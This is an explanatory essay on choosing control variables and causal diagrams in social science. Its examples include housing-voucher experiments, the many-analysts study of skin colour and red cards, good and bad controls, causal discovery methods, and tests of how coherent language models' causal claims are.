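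Moving many families into the same district would also change the treatment. A district of 4,000 people with a poverty rate of 8% has 320 poor residents. If 150 poor families of three or four people moved into vacant flats there, the rate would rise to nearly 19%. In the experiment, children who moved with the restricted voucher grew up in districts with poverty rates 22 points lower than the control group's and later earned $3,477 a year more. For ordinary vouchers, the figures were 12 points and $1,723. Each point of lower poverty was associated with about $150 more in yearly earnings, so if that relationship is causal and remains stable, a smaller drop in district poverty would mean a smaller gain.

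Economists usually respond to Lucas's critique by looking for relationships that are more likely to survive a change of policy, such as how many flats landlords would offer at each rent and how much tenants would pay. They then calculate the new rent at which supply equals demand. A structural causal model can include these equations, but as in the wharf example, the answer depends on their shape, which a diagram leaves out. Moving to Opportunity cannot provide the equations either, because its few thousand families, spread over five large cities, were too few to show how landlords would respond to vouchers for everyone.

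## Skin colour and red cards: whether drawing diagrams improves research

In the voucher experiment, a lottery decided which families got help, so researchers could compare the groups without first agreeing on what to control for. Most social data come without a lottery, so analysts have to choose their controls. Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues showed how much those choices can differ in *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018). They gave 29 teams the same football records and asked whether referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. A red card sends a player off for the rest of the match.

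The records covered 2,053 men who played in the top divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain in 2012–13. They listed the red cards each player had received from every referee he had met in his career, along with his position, height, weight, age, club and league. Two people who didn't know the research question rated the players' skin colour from photographs on a five-point scale. Each team chose a method, commented on other teams' methods without seeing their results, and could then revise its own.

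The teams' estimates ran from an odds ratio of 0.89 to one of 2.93, with a median of 1.31. At the median, the odds of a red card are 31% higher for players at the dark end of the skin-colour scale than for those at the light end. A player gets a red card in only about 4 of every 1,000 matches, so the difference is roughly one extra card in 800 matches. Twenty teams found a statistically significant difference, and nine did not. The teams used 21 different sets of controls. The analysts' expertise, their prior beliefs and the marks they gave each other's work did not explain much of the variation in their estimates.

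The full range makes the disagreement look worse than it was. The estimate of 2.93 had a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 78.66, so it contains almost no information, and 15 of the 29 estimates lie between 1.21 and 1.39. Even so, a reader who saw one analysis picked at random would have had nearly a one in three chance of seeing a result of no significant difference.

Analysts also disagree about data outside football. For *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), at least five people reanalysed one claim from each of 100 published studies. Nearly 500 analysts took part, and they often reached different conclusions, according to the Max Planck Society's *Felix Rusche contributed as an analyst to a large-scale international replication study* (2026).

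### How a control changes the question

Twenty of the 29 teams controlled for the player's position. A diagram shows what that does:

Skin tone → position → red card, skin tone → red card

Suppose coaches make 60% of dark-skinned players defenders but only 40% of light-skinned ones. Suppose also that referees ignore skin colour, and send off defenders in 6 matches out of 1,000 and other players in 3. Dark-skinned players then get 4.8 red cards per 1,000 matches and light-skinned players 4.2, a difference of 14%. Among players in the same position there is no difference. As with department in the Berkeley admissions data, both results are correct, and which one to use depends on whether the question is how often players are sent off or whether referees treat them differently.

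Club is harder. The file gives each player's club and league in 2014, when the researchers collected the data, but his red cards go back to his first professional match. A player's cards may therefore have affected which club he ended up at:

Skin tone → club in 2014 ← red cards

Suppose biased referees have sent off 30 of 100 dark-skinned players and 20 of 100 light-skinned players. The top clubs sign 50 light-skinned players without looking at their records, including 10 who have been sent off. They also sign 35 dark-skinned players, all with clean records. At the top clubs, 20% of light-skinned players and no dark-skinned players have a red card. At the other clubs, 20% of light-skinned players and 46% of dark-skinned players have one. An analyst who controls for club gets an average gap of 6.5 percentage points instead of the true 10.

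But clubs also teach players how hard to tackle, so a player's club at the time of a match could be a mediator, which an analyst interested only in referees would want to control for. During the project, one team leader noticed that controlling for club and league might explain why some teams had found no effect. The organisers asked the ten teams that had used these variables to rerun their models without them, then let each team choose which version to submit. The argument was partly about two different variables, a player's club at the time of the match and his current club, and the data included only his current club.

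### One question, 486 regressions

In 2021 two sociologists at LMU Munich argued that the teams had disagreed because the question was vague. They counted at least four interpretations. Some teams wanted the plain difference in red cards, which requires no controls. Most wanted to know whether referees discriminate, a question about a direct effect. Others looked for whatever best predicted red cards, and a few tried unusual methods to see what they would find.

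The two sociologists chose the discrimination question and drew a diagram for it. They left out goals scored, because a player who has been sent off has less time to score. They then ran 486 regressions, covering every combination of the remaining controls and several ways of measuring some of them. All the odds ratios were above 1, and the median was 1.28. The standard deviation of the odds ratios was 0.06, compared with 0.45 for the original teams.

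They are right that a study needs a precise estimand, but the drop from 0.45 to 0.06 is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Removing the two most extreme original estimates alone lowers the teams' standard deviation to about 0.18. The 486 regressions were also all of one type and used one sample, while the teams had varied both. Some of the 486 had no controls, so they answered the first question, not the second. Their results were close to the rest, so confusion between the two questions can't have caused much of the disagreement. Better evidence is that the ten teams that had clearly asked about discrimination had a standard deviation of 0.10.

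Including club made the most difference, lowering the odds ratio by 0.12 on average. The sociologists couldn't decide whether club was a mediator or a collider, so they kept it in some of the regressions. Bulbulia recommends a separate analysis for each disputed diagram, which would presumably have meant reporting two results.

Answers that agree can still all be wrong. The data count matches but not minutes played, and the sociologists calculated that an unrecorded factor only modestly related to skin tone and red cards would be enough to make the result statistically insignificant. They think referees probably don't discriminate at all, partly because darker-skinned players received fewer yellow cards, but the records can't confirm this.

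### Good and bad controls

*A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) uses 18 small diagrams to sort controls into types. The main types are below, using the city's training programme as the example. X is training, Y is having a job, Z is the possible control, and U is something nobody measured. X may affect Y in every row.

| Type of control | Arrows | What controlling for it does | Example |
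|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | X ← Z → Y | Removes bias | District, if job centres in poor districts push people into the course |
| Cause of the outcome only | Z → Y | No bias, usually a more precise estimate | Work experience, if the city allots places by lottery |
| Cause of the treatment only | Z → X | No bias, a less precise estimate | Distance to the training centre |
| The same, with a hidden confounder | Z → X ← U → Y | Can make the existing bias worse | Distance, if ambition also matters |
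| Mediator | X → Z → Y | Removes some or all of the effect | A certificate earned on the course |
| Effect of the treatment only | X → Z | No bias, a less precise estimate | Being on the course's mailing list |
| Effect of the outcome | Y → Z | Creates bias if the treatment has any effect | A car bought out of wages |

The fourth row surprises many people because controlling for distance makes the estimate worse. Suppose all relationships are linear, every variable is measured in standard deviations, and ambition raises training by 0.4 and employment by 0.3. The estimated effect of training is too high by 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. If distance accounts for half of the variation in training, controlling for it doubles the error to 0.24. Distance affects who trains for reasons unrelated to ambition, and controlling for it discards that useful variation. A researcher would do better to use distance as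 an instrument, as Miguel and colleagues used rain.

It is easy to control for an effect of the outcome by accident, because choosing a sample can have the same result. In Britain and the United States, men's average height seemed to fall during the nineteenth century, although the economy and childhood nutrition were improving. Some of the measurements come from army records. Cinelli and colleagues explain that taller men may have had better civilian jobs, which would have left the army with a sample selected partly by height.

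The birth weight example involves two of the problems. Babies of smokers die more often than other babies, but among babies with low birth weight, those of smokers die less often. Smoking lowers birth weight, and so do malnutrition and birth defects. A low-weight baby whose mother doesn't smoke must have some other reason for being small, and that reason is often more dangerous than smoking.

Many textbooks teach a simpler rule of controlling for things settled before the treatment and not for things that came after it. The table has an exception to each half, since distance comes before training and the mailing list after it, but the rule is still a decent first guess. With several candidate variables, whether to control for one can depend on which others are in the regression. Free software such as DAGitty will find a valid set of controls from a diagram, though the user still has to get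 the diagram right.

### Reading every coefficient as an effect

A regression gives a number for the treatment and one for each control. Reading them all as effects is an easy mistake, which Westreich and Greenland (2013) named in *The Table 2 Fallacy* after the table where medical articles often print such results.

Under the district-first diagram of the training survey, a regression of jobs on training and district gives +10 points for training, which is the causal effect. It also gives −40 points for living in the high-unemployment district, but the district's total effect is −34 points, since 48% of people there have jobs, compared with 82% in the other district. The −40 leaves out the 6 points that people in the high-unemployment district gain by training more.

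The estimate for the control can also be biased when the estimate for the treatment is sound. If family wealth affects both where people live and whether they find work, controlling for district still blocks the path from training through district and wealth to jobs, so the 10-point estimate for training remains valid. But the −40 for district now mixes the effect of district with the effect of wealth, and the regression output would not show this.

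### How researchers choose controls

Kohler, Class and Sawert (2024), in *Control variable selection in applied quantitative sociology*, reviewed all 118 research papers that the *European Sociological Review* published in 2016 and 2017. Of these, 95 interpreted associations adjusted for control variables. Kohler and colleagues found that 61% of the 95 didn't clearly define the quantity being estimated, 75% gave too little theoretical justification for their controls, and 59% misinterpreted the controls' coefficients. The review covers only two years of one journal, though a respected one. In two leading management journals, 47% of the regression papers from 2015 to 2020 discussed the size of the controls' effects. Some of those discussions may have been careful, so 47% is an upper limit on the share that misinterpreted them.

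A review of diagrams in health research by Tennant and colleagues (2021), cited in Ramos's *Asymptotic emergence of statistically supported false causal interpretation under unmeasured confounding* (2026), found that authors often under-reported the assumptions in their diagrams or left them implicit. Readers then can't check whether arrows were rightly left out.

Economists Prashant Garg and Thiemo Fetzer are building a database of the causal claims in economics papers, which could eventually show how practice is changing. Its entry for Imbens's essay on diagrams lists nine cause-and-effect pairs. Two are recognisably causal, such as the claim that a lack of empirical evidence for diagrams has kept economists from adopting them. The other seven describe what each framework is good for. A count of causal claims made this way will include many statements that nobody would think of testing.

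### Whether diagrams lead to better answers

There is very little evidence, all of it indirect, that researchers who draw diagrams get closer to the truth. A fair test would start with a question that a randomised trial has already answered. The organisers would hide the trial's control group, give many analysts the remaining data, and ask a random half of them to draw a diagram before choosing their control variables. Nobody seems to have done this. Cinelli and colleagues, Bulbulia, and Geraldo Bastías (*Credible causal inference beyond toy models*, 2024) all recommend diagrams, but argue mainly from worked examples.

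The football study can't show whether drawing diagrams makes results more accurate, because nobody knows the true effect of skin colour on red cards. At most, the Munich reanalysis suggests that people who agree on a question and a diagram will get similar numbers. It doesn't show that separate groups of experts would have drawn the same diagram, and the sociologists' doubts about club suggest they wouldn't have.

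Worked examples do show that able people make these mistakes. In *Causality and Statistical Learning* (Gelman, 2010), a review of Pearl's work, the statistician Andrew Gelman recalls that R. A. Fisher, a founder of modern statistics, once adjusted for an intermediate outcome when estimating a treatment's effect. Gelman concludes that without a good formal structure anyone can get confused. This is a sensible reason to draw a diagram, though it doesn't show how much error diagrams prevent.

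### Learning the diagram from data

When experts disagree about the arrows, researchers can try to infer them from the data. The classic method tests which pairs of variables become unrelated once others are held fixed. It connects the pairs that always stay related, finds the colliders, and then works out any other directions that follow. It leaves a connection undirected where equivalent diagrams differ on its direction.

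In *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, Ni (2026) reviews newer methods that look at more than independences. Two coin tosses can illustrate one of the ideas. Let X be +1 or −1 according to the first toss, and let Y be X plus a second toss scored the same way, so that Y is −2, 0 or 2. If we predict Y from X, the error is the second toss, which is independent of X. If we predict X from Y, the best straight-line guess is half of Y, which is exactly right when Y is −2 or 2 and wrong by 1 when Y is 0. Because this error depends on Y, Y → X can't be the right direction in a model where the errors are independent of the causes.

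The method fails if the chance elements follow a normal distribution, because the errors then look unrelated to the supposed cause whichever way the arrow points. Hidden common causes and measurement error can also make it unreliable. Another method assumes that the unexplained part of every variable has the same variance. Ni points out that this depends on the units, so switching from pounds to thousands of pounds could change which way an arrow seems to point. These methods all replace assumptions about particular arrows with assumptions about the whole system. In social science, assumptions about the whole system are usually harder to defend, since people know more about why families move house, for example, than about the distribution of everything left out of the model.

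### Gelman's objection

Gelman thinks learning diagrams from social data is hopeless for a more basic reason. "There are (almost) no true zeroes" in social life, he writes, so the independences the search relies on aren't there. In the comments on his blog post *“The Book of Why” by Pearl and Mackenzie* (Gelman, 2019), he adds that everything is connected to everything else in the problems he has worked on.

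Gelman's example comes from a book by the psychologist Steven Sloman, who considers intelligence, beer drinking and social status. Sloman says that if intelligence and status are unrelated among people who drink equal amounts, exactly one of three diagrams must be right, and an experiment on drinking would help to choose between them. Gelman doesn't see why only one can be true. Drinking might affect intelligence, intelligence might affect drinking, and status might both affect drinking and be affected by it. An experiment that confirmed one arrow wouldn't rule out the others.

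He allows some exceptions. Randomisation produces a real zero, and genes on different chromosomes may have independent effects. People also can't react to something they don't know, so a shopper who doesn't know the tax on apples responds only to their total price. The example of the landing fee on the invented wharf depended on a missing arrow of this kind.

The objection nearly rules out learning diagrams from surveys. It matters less to someone using a diagram to choose controls, who can read a missing arrow as an effect small enough to ignore. In a linear model, a hidden factor with standardised effects of 0.05 on both treatment and outcome adds only 0.0025 to the estimate. But a hundred such factors, all biasing the estimate in the same direction, add 0.25. So a critic has to ask how many small arrows are missing and whether their effects tend to cancel, which a diagram can't show because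 it records only whether each arrow is present. As Gelman puts it, people who think their model is purely qualitative are still making quantitative decisions about which effects to count as real.

His view also changes how to use the tests that some diagrams allow. With 95 million taxi rides, practically any missing arrow would fail a significance test, so a researcher should look at how large the unexpected association is.

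### Asking a language model

Other researchers ask language models to supply the arrows in a causal diagram. Jahn and Janzing (2026), in *Evaluating Bivariate Causal Statements Based on Mutual Compatibility*, note that judging one pair of variables at a time is easier for both people and models than drawing a whole diagram. They also note that nobody knows the right answers for most real systems, so they check whether a model's answers are compatible with one another.

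Suppose that schooling, income and health all correlate with one another at 0.5. A model claims that schooling raises income by 0.5 standard deviations, that schooling raises health by 0.5, and that income raises health by 0.5. Each claim on its own matches one correlation. But if all three hold, half of schooling's effect on health runs through income (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25), and the other 0.25 is separate. Because schooling raises income and also raises health separately, it adds 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 to the 0.5 correlation produced by income's own effect, for a total of 0.625. The observed 0.5 would then require a hidden factor that pushes income and health in opposite directions by just the right amount.

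Jahn and Janzing turn this into a score and count a negative one as evidence against the whole set of claims. When they applied it to language models' claims about social and economic indicators, the scores varied substantially between models and were strongly related to the models' general ability, which is encouraging for users of the best models. But Jahn and Janzing treat a positive score as inconclusive, because a set of claims can be coherent and wrong. The test also takes claims pair by pair, so it doesn't show whether a model can produce a diagram that a sociologist could safely use to choose controls.

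### Hidden causes and borrowed diagrams

Ramos describes what can happen when a study leaves a common cause unmeasured. Suppose that chronic stress, which a survey doesn't record, makes people lose their jobs, drink more coffee and sleep badly, and that neither coffee nor sleep affects employment. With a large enough survey, a researcher who tests each variable is almost certain to find that coffee "causes" unemployment. Other researchers will replicate the finding, because the association is real. Successful replication therefore gives no reassurance about this mistake, although it does about most other statistical mistakes.

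A diagram helps only if its author has thought about stress, and some authors may not have thought much. Geraldo Bastías describes how social scientists fit their studies into a few standard templates, such as the instrumental variable, and use the label partly to signal credibility. Anyone can copy the diagram for an instrumental variable into an article in a minute, and it looks the same whether the instrument is rainfall or a voucher lottery.

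Many social scientists prefer a well-understood natural experiment to a diagram because, they say, society is too complex for anyone to draw everything that affects a person's income. Geraldo Bastías replies that a useful diagram can be minimal and doesn't commit its author to more than the study already assumes. A cautious researcher can start with every arrow that anyone could reasonably suggest and remove only those they can argue against. They may well find that no effect can be identified from the data, which is useful to know before running regressions.

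Once the assumptions are drawn in a diagram, the data can sometimes contradict them. If skin tone affected red cards only through position, players in the same position would be sent off equally often whatever their skin tone. Regressions that control for position still tend to find a difference, so a diagram with only that path is probably too simple.

Other people can also find faults that the data can't reveal. An anonymous reviewer of the Munich reanalysis pointed out that very competitive players might be drawn to certain positions and also get more red cards. Position would then be a collider as well as a mediator, and controlling for it would bias the estimate of discrimination, as controlling for residence did in Kruskal's version of the Berkeley data. The sociologists put this point in a footnote, but it applies equally to the 20 teams that controlled for position in the original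 project, even though the analysts there had spent months criticising one another's lists of controls.
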